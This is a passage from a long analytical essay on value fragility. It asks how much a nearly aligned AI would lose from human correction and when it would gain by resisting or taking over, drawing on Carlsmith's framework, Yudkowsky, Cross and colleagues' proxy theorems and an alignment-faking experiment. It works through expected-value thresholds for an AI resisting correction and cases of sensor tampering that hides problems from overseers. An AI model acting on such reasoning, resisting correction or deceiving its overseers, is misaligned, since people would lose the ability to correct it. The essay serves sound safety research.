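A shift of 0.1 causes little loss here only because the peak is wide. If V were 1 − 100(x − d)², the AI would lose everything from the same shift. The loss also depends on how many features there are and how the AI combines its scores for them. If a hundred features are each off by 0.1 and the AI averages their scores, it still loses 1%. If it multiplies them, so that one complete failure ruins everything, it keeps only 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. Yudkowsky's claim that losing one of several values would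 make the future worthless is closer to multiplication. Someone who accepts his claim could agree that each error is slight and still expect the total loss to be large.

In the smooth example, H and A are close together. The all-city and all-wilderness futures were opposites, but neither side lost much either, and the losses are even smaller when the weights are closer. Suppose one unit of resources can be split between two goods, a and b. Humans value a unit of a at 0.51 and a unit of b at 0.49, while the AI values a at 0.49 and b at 0.51. Humans would produce only a and the AI only b, but each would value its own universe at 0.51 and the other's at 0.49, which is about 96% as much.

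If the weights are closer together, at 0.501 and 0.499, the two universes are still exact opposites, but each side loses only 0.4%. A small change in the weights can switch the best choice from all a to all b while barely changing the value of either. This weakens any argument that infers how much each side would lose directly from how different the two optimized futures would look.

The futures are opposites because each extra unit of a good is worth as much as the one before. If the value of each good instead grew with the square root of its amount, quadrupling the amount would only double the value. With the original weights, people would then produce about 52% a and 48% b, and the AI would reverse the proportions. Each side would lose less than 0.1% of the value by getting the other's future instead of its own.

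### Jenner and Treutlein's reply

In their October 2022 *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein agree with Grace that some small differences between functions are fine. If two functions differ only slightly on every state of the world, behaviour that is optimal by one is almost optimal by the other. But they worry about a function that is close to perfect on simple cases, such as those people can easily understand, and completely wrong on some others.

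Jenner and Treutlein's main example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on the world, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. An AI trained on human approval may have values that are about right in most normal situations but also give this one a high score. They don't think more training examples would solve the problem. Even if an AI learned perfectly which of any two outcomes people would say they preferred, optimizing for their answers wouldn't be safe, because people can prefer what merely looks good. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another page of MIRI's online resources, raises a similar doubt about a "goodness" direction that researchers found inside an AI. Many things accompany real goodness but sometimes diverge from it, so MIRI doubts that a superintelligence steering hard in that direction would produce a good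 result.

The reply gives Grace the example she asked for, a slight difference that would be catastrophic, at least if a difference counts as slight when it rarely shows up in ordinary situations. The difference is enormous when measured by e, because U and V disagree almost completely about a future with false sensor readings. Grace could fairly say that she had another sort of difference in mind. But she also argued that training leaves only small differences, and an AI with this fault might look just as well trained as one that gives nature a little too much weight.

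Grace's argument about the region holds up better as a claim about people. Jenner and Treutlein say that the differences between people seem closer to the bounded kind, since presumably everyone would dislike the tampered sensors if they knew about the tampering. That supports Grace's view that people can live with each other's values, and gives some reason to reject the idea that everyone is a paperclipper to everyone else. It doesn't show that an AI's values will fall in the same region, since an AI could agree with people about nearly everything they can check and still prefer the false readings.

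The comparison with faces is weakened most. Jenner and Treutlein point out that a face generator produces more examples of something it has already seen. Nobody has examples of superhuman performance for an AI to imitate. One could instead train a network to recognise faces and search for the image it scores highest, but with current systems that image isn't a face. Grace's generated portraits show that an AI can learn what faces are usually like without leaving out features such as the nose, but not that it can recognise the best possible face, or the best possible future, when it searches far beyond its examples.

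Jenner and Treutlein, like Grace, write about what people would lose, but the AI could lose much less. Suppose that a network scores a strange pattern at 100 and an ordinary photograph of a face at 99. A person looking for a face would find the pattern useless, but the network scores the photograph only 1% lower. Similarly, suppose that an AI wants the sensors on Earth to report that all is well. In a human-aligned future, untampered sensors might read 95 out of 100, while tampering would raise the readings to 100. The AI would then lose only 5% in the human-aligned future, even though people would lose almost everything if the AI got its way. But if the AI wanted as many favourable readings as possible, it could fill the universe with sensors, and the few that people needed would be worth almost nothing to it.

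## The case that even a small loss can be enough to resist

On the third view, the size of an AI's loss in a human-aligned future affects its decision to resist only when resistance might fail or would require a sacrifice. If the AI could get its own way without risk or sacrifice, any improvement would be reason enough to resist. For example, an AI that wants good readings from the sensors on Earth might lose only 5% in a human-aligned future, but it might still resist under those conditions.

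Shulman (2010) makes an early version of this comparison in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. He argues that whether an AI attacks people depends mainly on how well it expects to do by cooperating compared with fighting. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is less likely to win, so it also has less reason to try.

### Five factors in the decision

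Carlsmith divides the comparison into five factors. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, mainly discusses AIs that try to take over the world, but says the framework also covers milder acts, such as interfering with changes to an AI's goals. In a 2025 version, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system to steal $10 million. If she got away with it, she would have to move abroad and live under another name. The factors are:

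- Satisfaction: how much she values her best honest option, which is to carry on with her job.
- Ambition: how much she wants the $10 million, given that she would have to spend it as a fugitive.
- Inhibition: how much she objects to what she would have to do along the way, such as lying and stealing.
- Chance of success: in her case, about 50%.
- Aversion to failure: how much she wants to avoid the outcomes in which the theft fails, some of which end in her arrest.

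Suppose a nearly aligned AI's best peaceful option is to accept correction, which leads to the human-aligned future, H. Its satisfaction is then V(H). If successful resistance would bring about its own future, A, its ambition is V(A). The AI's loss is the gap between the two, V(A) − V(H), and we can't infer anything about the other three factors from it.

But successful resistance might get the AI much less than A. Carlsmith points out that you might like to have a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not if taking it would reduce it to a nuclear wasteland. An AI that needed help from other AIs with different values would probably have to share the future with them. An AI might also avoid correction without gaining control over the future. In his later version, Carlsmith describes an AI that could manipulate its training to protect its values but couldn't escape or take over the world. The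 AI with the extra weight on nature might hide that weight from its makers and still have no say in how much land they build on.

### How likely success has to be

If A scores 1, failed resistance scores 0 and H scores h, then resisting with a chance p of success has an expected score of p. An AI that ranks gambles by their expected score, and faces no other downsides, gains by resisting only if p is greater than h. The risk of failure must therefore be less than its share lost, 1 − h.

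Suppose h is 0.99, as it might be if similar values usually lead to futures that both sides like. Resisting then raises the AI's expected score only if its chance of success is above 99%. With a 95% chance, it would expect to score 0.95 by resisting and 0.99 by accepting. If h is 0.05, as the fragility argument suggests, any chance above 5% is enough. An AI with a 10% chance would double its expected score by resisting, from 0.05 to 0.10.

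One reader of Carlsmith's framework guessed that AIs would value their best peaceful option at very close to zero, because their values would have almost no overlap with ours. That is a reasonable estimate of h for an AI with unrelated values. Applying it to a nearly aligned AI also requires the claim that value is fragile.

If inhibitions and other downsides lower the value of resisting by k, the threshold rises and p has to be greater than h + k. When h is 0.99, a k of 0.01 makes resistance pointless even if success is certain. When h is 0.05, the same k only raises the required chance of success from 5% to 6%.

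Carlsmith uses an example he recalls from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show how easily risk can outweigh a small gain. An AI with the task of making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith notes that this looks less appealing if the attempt has even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, taking over could add at most 0.1 percentage points to its chance of success, so a 1% risk of losing the paperclip would be about ten times too high.

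But a small loss doesn't guarantee that h is close to 1, because h also depends on what happens if resistance fails. In the table of four futures, the AI scored its own future at 80 and the human-aligned future at 79.5. Its loss was always half a point, but the chance of success it would need varies enormously:

| What follows failed resistance | V-score | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
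| An empty universe | 0 | More than 99.4% |
| Cities nearly everywhere | 72 | More than 94% |
| A future slightly worse than H | 79.4 | More than 17% |
| H, because people correct the AI anyway | 79.5 | Any chance at all |

The third threshold, for example, is (79.5 − 79.4) / (80 − 79.4), or about 17%. In the last row, the AI has nothing to lose by trying, unless resisting has some other downside. An AI that would lose only a little from correction will therefore accept it only if a failed attempt to resist would be much worse for it than correction, or if it has some other reason not to resist.

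### When success is certain and free

If success is certain and resisting has no downside, the AI gains by resisting whenever h is below 1. An AI that would get 99% of what it wants from a human-run world would still have a reason to take over to get the remaining 1%.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for expecting an AI takeover relies on this easy case. Bostrom and Yudkowsky tend to imagine a superintelligence that can take over very easily and in many different ways. It is almost sure to succeed, so it needn't worry about failure, and with so many routes it can probably find one that its inhibitions allow. Any advantage it sees in taking over, however slight, is then enough. Carlsmith notes that a high chance of success and a wide choice of routes are separate assumptions, though he expects them to go together.

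In the easy case, the AI has a reason to take over even if it would value a human-run future almost as highly as its own, so the argument doesn't require fragility. Fragility would explain why people would hate what the AI did afterward. Carlsmith observes that the reasoning seems to apply even to an AI with excellent values. Such an AI might choose a lawful route to power and use that power well, but it would still have a reason to take it. He quotes Yudkowsky's description of an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection, and that optimizes the galaxies without letting anyone stop it.

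If that AI's values match human values exactly, V equals U and it would lose nothing in the best possible human-aligned future. But people might fall short of that future. If they would achieve 99% of what is possible by their own values, and the AI could achieve all of it, h would be 0.99 even with no error in the AI's values. So developers can't remove the incentive in the easy case just by making the AI's values more accurate.

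Carlsmith allows for exceptions. An AI might have values that rule out every available means of taking control, or it might consider taking control bad in itself, perhaps because it cares about fairness, legitimacy or pluralism. In the second case, the AI would value a future less if it had seized power to create it, so successful resistance would be worth less than 1. If that value was below h, the AI would accept correction even if resistance was certain to succeed.

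It may be hard to forbid every route to takeover. An AI with a rule against lying might mislead people in ways that don't meet its own definition of a lie. Carlsmith suspects this may be manageable if developers have good control over the AI's inhibitions, since they could also forbid manipulation, hacking, anything people wouldn't approve of at the time, and takeover itself. But they can't forbid too much, because the AI still has to be useful.

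In a reply to Carlsmith's framework, Matthew Barnett questioned whether an easy takeover would be worthwhile. An AI could sell its labour and build wealth lawfully, whereas a violent takeover would waste resources and give people and other AIs a reason to fight back. Another reader answered that these costs simply mean takeover isn't easy. Barnett replied that an AI could be very likely to succeed and still end up one paperclip worse off, because the gains from takeover relative to compromise can shrink as takeover gets easier. This happens in the threshold comparison when p is close to 1 but k is larger than 1 − h. His objection is therefore especially relevant to an AI that would already get 99% of what it wanted peacefully.

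Nobody knows whether any AI will be in the easy position. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" if AI capabilities advance very fast, but not obvious, because the first superintelligence would appear in a world that already had many slightly weaker AIs. People could use those AIs to improve security and monitor the new one. He is also interested in the weaker AIs' own incentives, since they could help people make later systems safe. Resistance would be riskier for them, so their choice would depend more on how much they expected to lose.

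### What the goal-preservation argument shows

In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the 2025 online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the titanium-cube argument to almost all goals. Another part of the resources, reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, applies the argument to developers who plan to improve an AI's goals step by step, and argues that most smart AIs would have an incentive to subvert every step.

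Some preferences do not give an AI this incentive. Yudkowsky and Soares retell an old joke about a man who is glad he dislikes spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't stand it. His only objection to spinach is that he dislikes it, so he would lose nothing by coming to enjoy it. An AI's extra weight on nature is different, because it concerns how much wilderness will exist, whatever the AI later thinks of wilderness.

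For an AI with that kind of preference, the argument shows that h is below 1, but not how far below. Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that an AI's current goal is "far less likely to be achieved" if people redirect the AI to something else. This is plausible for their AI that wants titanium cubes, since an AI with other goals would have little reason to make many cubes. But the AI that puts extra weight on nature would still pursue human welfare and wilderness after its correction, only in different proportions. Showing that h is far below 1 would require a separate argument, such as the one from fragility.

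In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research told Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic AI model, that they were training it to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The model resisted changes to its preferences, a result that Yudkowsky and Soares say researchers in their field had long expected. This is evidence that an AI can act to protect its values. But the planned change was large by the model's own standards, so we can infer little from the experiment about how an AI would respond to a slight correction.

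Splitting a correction into small steps wouldn't necessarily weaken an AI's incentive to resist. An AI that foresees the whole series will compare its own future with the one at the end, so it will expect to lose as much as if its makers had corrected it all at once. Only an AI that looks no further than the next step would expect a smaller loss.

People often travel, go to university and start families knowing that this may change their values. They may have some reason to keep their present values, but other benefits outweigh it. Carlsmith similarly argues that showing power would help an AI achieve some goal doesn't show that it will seek power, because it may have other motives and the attempt may fail. Tarsney (2025) uses a formal model in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks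 this may do little to predict what an agent will do. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the agents closest to the easy case.

Some results suggest that the incentive to resist is more than negligible. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something to do so. How much an agent would give up still depends on what it stands to lose. In the threshold comparison, an AI that was certain to succeed would give up at most 1 − h to avoid correction, which is 0.01 if h is 0.99. An AI might also lose far more from shutdown than from a slight correction, because there might be no AI with similar values left to carry on its work.

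Developers may be able to remove the incentive to resist. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a method that scores each of an AI's actions by how well it would have served the original goal if the AI had rejected any updates. The AI then gains nothing by actually rejecting them, even if accepting them would be a large loss by the standard of its original goal. In simple navigation puzzles and coding tasks, systems with these goals accepted shutdown and goal changes, and still performed well when nobody intervened. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training can reliably produce this disposition in a much more capable AI. They expect such an AI to learn a brittle substitute that looks right during training, so it might still have a reason to resist.

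## What it takes for two sets of values to be close

Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about what happens when an AI's values are close to human ones, and they also measure closeness differently. Yudkowsky imagines mutating a 1,000-byte specification of happiness, so for him two sets of values are close if a few edits to the description of one produce the other's. Grace compares an AI's errors with the differences among people.

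Values can be close in one sense and far apart in the other. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short outline of a research problem, gives an extreme example. Putting a minus sign in front of a value function changes its description by about one bit, but an AI that optimizes the result will aim for the worst possible future. The outline also says that small changes usually have small effects, as they did for the smooth function with the slightly shifted peak.

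### Which changes and which distance

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised the problem when he reviewed Grace's 2019 essay on fragility and the discussion beneath it. He thought people were arguing about whether value is fragile without noticing that fragility is a measure of how much worse the future gets, by human standards, when the motives of whoever shapes it change. That depends on which changes you consider and on the process that turns motives into a future.

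For example, altering an AI's utility function directly is different from altering the training in which it learns one. Releasing an AI that always takes its best option is also different from releasing a "quantilizer", which picks at random from some top fraction of its options, such as the best 1%. Someone who expects a single maximizer to take over quickly will call value fragile, while someone who expects many limited systems, kept roughly in line by incentives, will say it isn't. Turner argues that the two may agree about human values and disagree only about which kind of AI is coming.

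John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented on Grace's essay that nobody knows which measure of distance is relevant. Two things that seem similar to a person may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world. Value might therefore survive any error that people would consider small, but not errors that are small by the AI's standards. Wentworth added that value is definitely fragile under many mathematically simple measures of distance.

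Unlike Turner, he didn't want to include the whole process in the definition of fragility. He argued that the concept is useful because a single answer can apply to many scenarios. He would first ask on which measures of distance value is fragile, then work out which measure matters in a given scenario. If one AI takes over quickly, the relevant measure probably depends on what that AI regards as similar. If companies run many competing AIs, two outcomes might count as similar when they are equally profitable.

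Wentworth and Turner agreed on most of this once Wentworth wrote the question out. In his version, an AI picks the reachable future that V ranks highest, and the question is whether U(A) is close to U(H). The process matters because it determines which futures the AI can reach. Turner said this was basically what he had in mind, although he hadn't decided whether it would lead to good theorems. This version leaves out Turner's quantilizer, which usually doesn't pick the best reachable future.

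Wentworth also sketched what an answer might look like. Describe each future near H by how far it lies from H in several directions, and call these distances δ₁, δ₂ and so on. Close to H, the human loss is then approximately

½(λ₁δ₁² + λ₂δ₂² + …)

Each λ measures how sharply U curves downward in one direction. (The λs are the eigenvalues of the matrix of U's second derivatives, with their signs reversed.) Suppose U(H) is 1, an empty universe scores 0, and there are two directions, with λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 200. If an AI's favourite future is 0.1 away from H in the first direction, it scores only 0.0001 less than H. People care far more about the second direction, so a future 0.1 away from H in that direction scores 0, the same as an empty universe.

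The harm also depends on which futures the AI can reach. If the only reachable futures near H lie in directions where U is almost flat, they are all nearly as good as H, and an error in the AI's values does little damage. If the AI can move in a direction where U curves sharply, people are vulnerable to errors in that direction.

Wentworth warned that this toy model has a very long list of problems. One is that it covers only futures near H. V could match U perfectly there and still have a higher peak elsewhere.

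### Agreeing about almost every future

Cross and colleagues study functions with this fault. They imagine researchers who train an AI, check that its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and then release it to optimize the world. Any function that passes is a proxy for U. They ask whether some proxy would still lead to disaster if a sufficiently powerful AI pursued it.

They define an optimizer as a rule that takes V, a starting probability for every state of the world, and a number k that represents the AI's power. It returns a new set of probabilities, and has to meet four conditions:

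- When k is zero, the probabilities stay as they were.
- Increasing k never lowers the expected V-score.
- As k grows without limit, the AI becomes certain to reach a state that scores as close as you like to the top of V.
- As k grows without limit, the expected V-score approaches the top of V.

The last two conditions are equivalent when the scores have an upper and a lower limit, as they do in all the paper's results. The Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(kV) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two states start out equally likely, with V scores of 1.0 and 0.9, the higher-scoring state ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other when k is 10. When k is 100, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely, so small differences in V decide the outcome once the AI is powerful enough.

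V is "catastrophic" for U if the expected U-score approaches the lowest score of any state as k grows, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimizer the AI uses. V is "η-catastrophic" if the expected U-score ends up at or below η, for some η below the best score. The human loss is then at least U(H) − η.

Under this definition, a function can be dangerous without being catastrophic. For example, if V ranks a wonderful state and a terrible one joint top, V isn't catastrophic, because some optimizers would choose the wonderful one.

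In the paper's simplest case, the world has N possible states, and U and V both score each state from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). V passes the test if it differs from U on at most a fraction β of the states. If people regard no state as perfect and don't score all states equally, then by Theorem 4.1 a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1/N.

V can pass the test and still allow a catastrophe if it disagrees with U about a single state. It could score the state that people consider worst at 1 and match U on every other state. The paper's example is a railway AI that agrees with people about every setting of the switches except the one that causes a crash. If β is below 1/N, the test excludes catastrophe, but only because V then has to be identical to U. A world with thirty yes-or-no features has over a billion states, and the researchers would have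 to get the score of every one right.

People are safer if they regard some states as perfect. Suppose that P of the N states get a U-score of 1, and that U takes at least three different values. By Theorem 4.2, a catastrophic proxy V exists exactly when β is at least (P + 1)/N. V must score all P perfect states below 1, since an optimizer might otherwise choose one of them, and it must also raise the score of the worst state. With a million states, of which a thousand are perfect, V would have to give the wrong score to at least 1,001 of them.

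That protects people only from functions that lead to disaster under every optimizer. V could differ at a single state, giving the worst one a value of 1, the same as the thousand perfect states. An AI that chose at random among its 1,001 top-rated states would have about a 0.1% chance of bringing about the worst one.

A realistic test would also tolerate small differences in score. In the continuous version, each state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. U and V are continuous, and each reaches 0 and 1 somewhere. V passes if, at a randomly drawn state, the probability that it differs from U by more than α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that a catastrophic proxy exists for every U, however small α and β are.

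Their proof shows how to build one. In a simple example, states are drawn evenly from a single dimension, α is 0.02 and β is 0.001. V starts as a copy of U, trimmed so that no score is below 0.01 or above 0.99, which changes each score by at most 0.01. It then gets a thin spike that rises to 1 at a state U scores at 0. V also has to reach 0 somewhere, so it gets a downward spike at another state. If each spike is 0.0004 wide, the two together cover 0.08% of the states, which is less than the 0.1% that β allows, so V counts as close to U. But the only state that V scores at 1 is one that people score at 0, and a powerful enough optimizer of V will end up there.

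A thousand random checks would miss both spikes about 45% of the time, and thinner spikes would be harder to find. The theorem doesn't apply if the researchers always check the worst state. But they would have to know which state that is, and V could still have a spike right beside it, at a state that is almost as bad.

A quantilizer would be much safer with the same V. If it picks at random from the top 1% of states, it lands on the upward spike at most 4% of the time, since 0.0004 is 4% of 0.01. In general, a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q has at most a β/q chance of choosing a state where V is badly wrong, as long as its options are distributed like the states in the test. A low rate of disagreement is therefore useful evidence about an AI that optimizes mildly, but it guarantees almost nothing about one that optimizes without limit. Cross and colleagues suggest developing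 quantilizers for this reason.

Small errors can also add up over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an AI that collects rewards at every step, and whose reward function is correct except that it gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means to something else. Suppose reaching the real goal earns 100 points, but the AI then spends 99 steps earning nothing before it can try again, so it averages one point per step. If its reward function gives 5 points per step for the instrumental goal, which in itself is worth nothing, the AI will stay at the instrumental goal forever and people will get nothing.

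The two reward functions differ in only one situation, by a twentieth of the largest reward. Turner mentions a version of the 2e bound that limits the loss at each step. Here e is 5, so the bound allows people to lose up to 10 points per step, although they could have gotten at most one point per step.

### Caring about all the same things

A spiked function would be odd for an AI to have, and Yudkowsky's three minds each lack an entire value. Cross and colleagues also consider an AI whose function has no spikes and leaves out no value. Suppose that human value depends on a list of attributes, such as happiness or the number of cats, and that more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. Their remaining test requires V to increase with every attribute on the list. They call V a "tradeoff proxy" if it passes, because it can then differ from U only in how it trades one attribute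 against another.

The attributes compete for resources, so not every combination is possible. A possible combination is on the Pareto frontier if increasing any attribute would mean reducing another. An AI with a tradeoff proxy will always aim for the frontier, since anywhere else it could increase one attribute without reducing any other. Cross and colleagues prove that every point on the frontier maximizes some tradeoff proxy. It follows (Theorem 6.1) that, when the attributes can't grow without limit, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when people would score some point on the frontier at η or lower.

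Their example is an AI that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. It cares about the number of meals served and about customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. With a fixed budget, it can make a few excellent meals from expensive ingredients or many poor ones from cheap ingredients. At one end of the frontier, it serves as many meals as possible and no customer is satisfied. Some tradeoff proxy ranks that point highest, even though an AI with that proxy would always prefer happier customers if the number of meals stayed the same.

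How bad this is depends on what the owner wants. Let m stand for meals and s for satisfaction, with m² + s² no more than 100 and neither below zero. If the owner's score is the sum of the two, the best score is about 14.1 and the all-meals point scores 10. Taking no meals and no satisfaction as the baseline, the owner loses 29% of the best score. If the owner instead cares mainly about the lower of the two, and the score is that amount plus 1% of the sum, the best score is about 7.2 and the all-meals point scores 0.1, so the owner loses almost 99%.

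This is consistent with the earlier result that an AI with weights of 0.65 and 0.35, instead of 0.70 and 0.30, would lose at most about 20%. The test for a tradeoff proxy doesn't limit the exchange rate between attributes. An AI that would disappoint a thousand customers to serve one more meal would pass, though few people would call it nearly aligned. To exclude such an AI, the researchers would have to check how much weight it gives each attribute, as well as whether it gives any.

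Even when the exchange rates are known, how much people lose depends on which combinations are possible. In another of the paper's examples, people value 2a + b and the AI values a + 2b. If a² + b² can be at most 100, people get 80% of their best possible score when the AI chooses. If a + b can be at most 10, with neither below zero, the AI produces only b and people get half.

The test usually rules out the worst state. An AI that wants more of everything would choose a state on the frontier, and normally some state off the frontier has less of everything and is worse. In the restaurant, that would be a kitchen that serves no meals and pleases nobody. Cross and colleagues draw a slanted, diamond-shaped set of possibilities whose worst point for people lies on the frontier, but they don't consider such shapes very natural. They say the same of shapes for which no tradeoff proxy is even partially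 catastrophic.

### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) earlier studied an AI whose values omit at least one attribute. They give conditions under which every proxy that omits an attribute is bad. This is a stronger kind of conclusion than showing that some bad proxy exists, but it covers a narrower class of errors.

In their model, each attribute has a floor, and limited resources prevent the AI from raising all of them at once. Their first theorem shows that if the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its floor. If one were above its floor, the AI could lower it a little further and use the freed resources for something it values.

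They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. U is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement, and every floor is zero. It ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. If the platform started with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, its total was 18, so the optimization left it worse off.

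Lower floors could make the damage much greater. In Theorem 2, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every proxy that omits an attribute can do unlimited harm exactly when a condition called compactness holds. Compactness roughly means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. Unlimited harm means that if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, the AI will eventually push the world to any given U-score or below.

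In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors may not be low. Suppose that people care equally about happiness, x, and beauty, y, that neither can be below zero, and that 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The best world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that cares only about happiness will produce about 4.25 of it and no beauty. The total then falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, but people end up worse off only in the first.

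Compactness is too strong because it excludes every U that has a lowest possible score. Neth puts the sum of happiness and beauty through an S-shaped function, which maps the scores to values between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The AI makes the same choice as before, and people still prefer the balanced world, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every world that people consider best has at least one omitted attribute above its floor, so an AI that drives every omitted attribute to its floor can't produce such a world. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and any possible world where it is at its floor is worse than the present one, so the AI will eventually leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. For example, a university department that rewards the number of publications might do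 well to accept slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

Neither condition implies that people lose nearly everything. Neth's "ideal proxy loss" is the same as the human loss, U(H) − U(A), and Minimal Balance guarantees only that it is above zero. In the example of happiness and beauty, people lose 2.4 points out of 6.64, or 36% if an empty universe scores zero. Value fragility requires the further assumption that a world without beauty would be almost worthless, however happy it was. Yudkowsky assumes something similar about boredom and consciousness, and these theorems don't show whether he is right.

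Neth also points out that a proxy can go wrong without omitting anything. It might give the right attributes the wrong weights, which is the problem Cross and colleagues took up, or it might track something that is only correlated with what people value. The first theorem also covers the correlated case, because its proof requires only that V increases with whatever V measures. The AI puts all its resources into what V measures, and what people wanted falls to its minimum.

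People may not need a V that is right about every possible future if they can keep replacing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that people update the AI's objective at regular intervals, and that the AI doesn't waste resources. At each update, people tell the AI to pursue the attributes that would currently benefit them most for the resources used. As long as the world doesn't change too much between updates, every step is an improvement. If the AI can also keep the other attributes constant, and people choose the attributes in a slightly different way, the process leads to the best possible state.

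Neth objects that this would require people to measure every attribute, and if they could, they would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding plan is to stop the AI whenever things seem to be getting worse, but people may not notice in time. Both plans require an AI that lets people change its objective or switch it off. An AI that is right only about the near future is therefore close enough if it accepts correction, but may be very dangerous if it doesn't.

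### Whether training would produce a bad proxy

Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They say their spiked function isn't particularly natural, and they expect that the most natural functions that pass a strict test would be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each function. One approach is to treat simpler functions as more likely, because there is evidence that machine learning tends to produce them. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so you can make any given function's probability as high or as low as you like by choosing the language.

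*Formalizing the fragility of values* contains a guess that a non-trivial fraction of the values an AI might realistically end up with would lead to catastrophe, and another non-trivial fraction to a good outcome. No theorem yet supports either half. The existing theorems also measure only the human loss, so even a proof that people would lose everything in A wouldn't establish how much the AI would lose in H.

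Winter Cross, who proved the main theorems, accepts that a different test would exclude the worst cases: a limit on the largest difference between U and V on any state, which is the e in the 2e bound. The spiked function would fail this test, because it differs from U by a full point at the top of the spike. But Cross doubts that anyone could carry it out, because changing V in one tiny region can greatly alter the largest difference.

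Knowing that neither function can change abruptly would help. Suppose U and V each change by at most 10 points per unit of distance. In one dimension, a thousand evenly spaced checks would be enough, because the difference between the functions could grow by only about 0.01 between any state and the nearest checked state. In thirty dimensions, however, an equally fine grid would require about 10⁹⁰ checks.

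## Whether the AI loses as much as humans would

Most arguments that similar values lead to disaster, including those in *Value is Fragile* and by Cross and colleagues, are about what people would lose. To conclude that an AI would find a human-aligned future just as bad, you also have to assume that the damage is similar in both directions. Carlsmith's argument reaches this conclusion partly by treating closeness of values as symmetric.

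Closeness may well be symmetric, but the losses needn't be. Suppose people and the AI have value functions for which people lose nearly everything and the AI loses almost nothing. If they swapped functions, the AI would lose nearly everything and people almost nothing, yet any symmetric measure of distance would give the same result as before. The distance between two functions therefore doesn't determine which side would lose more.

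Carlsmith comes close to this point with his example of an agent that wants a single paperclip. Neither Yudkowsky nor Cross and colleagues calculate what the AI would lose in their examples, although the definitions of the two losses are enough to work it out.

### What the two losses add up to

Adding the AI's loss, V(A) − V(H), to the human loss, U(H) − U(A), and grouping the terms by future gives:

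AI's loss + human loss = [V(A) − U(A)] − [V(H) − U(H)]

The first bracket is how much higher the AI scores its own future than people do. The second is how much higher the AI scores the human-aligned future than people do, which may be negative. If the brackets are equal, the losses add up to zero, and since neither loss can be negative, both are zero.

The brackets determine the total loss but not how it is split between people and the AI. Suppose that U and V agree about H, while the AI scores A at 100 and people score it at 0. The losses then add up to 100. If both functions score H at 90, people lose 90 and the AI loses 10, but if both score it at 10, people lose 10 and the AI loses 90. The functions disagree by the same amounts in both cases, but the AI scores H much closer to its favourite in the first.

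The total is meaningful only if U and V share a scale. Cross and colleagues assume one that runs from 0 to 1.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes several ways that people who are unsure which moral view is right could compare value across views. They could treat the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future as equal on every view, or do the same with the difference between the worst feasible future and the best. They could also give every view's valuations the same standard deviation over a fixed range of outcomes. In Forethought's example, the choice of method affects whether a cautious option looks better than a risky one. Forethought finds it implausible to set the scale by the best or worst feasible future, because learning that the reachable universe is larger than expected would then change how much weight each view gets. Anyone who claims that an AI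 would lose more value than people would, and not just a larger share of the value it could have had, also has to choose a scale.

Losses are simpler to express as shares, with both functions rescaled so that a common baseline scores 0 and each side's favourite future scores 1. V(A) and U(H) are then both 1. The AI therefore loses a share of 1 − V(H), which equals U(H) − V(H), or how much less the AI likes the human-aligned future than people do. People lose a share of 1 − U(A), which equals V(A) − U(A), or how much more the AI likes its own future than they do. So the AI's loss depends only on the disagreement about H, and the human loss only on the disagreement about A. An AI could disagree with people about one future and agree with them about the other.

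### The railway from both sides

The AI in Cross and colleagues' railway example controls two switches at a junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight on, because a turn slows a train down, and the AI agrees with them about every setting except the crash:

| Setting | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
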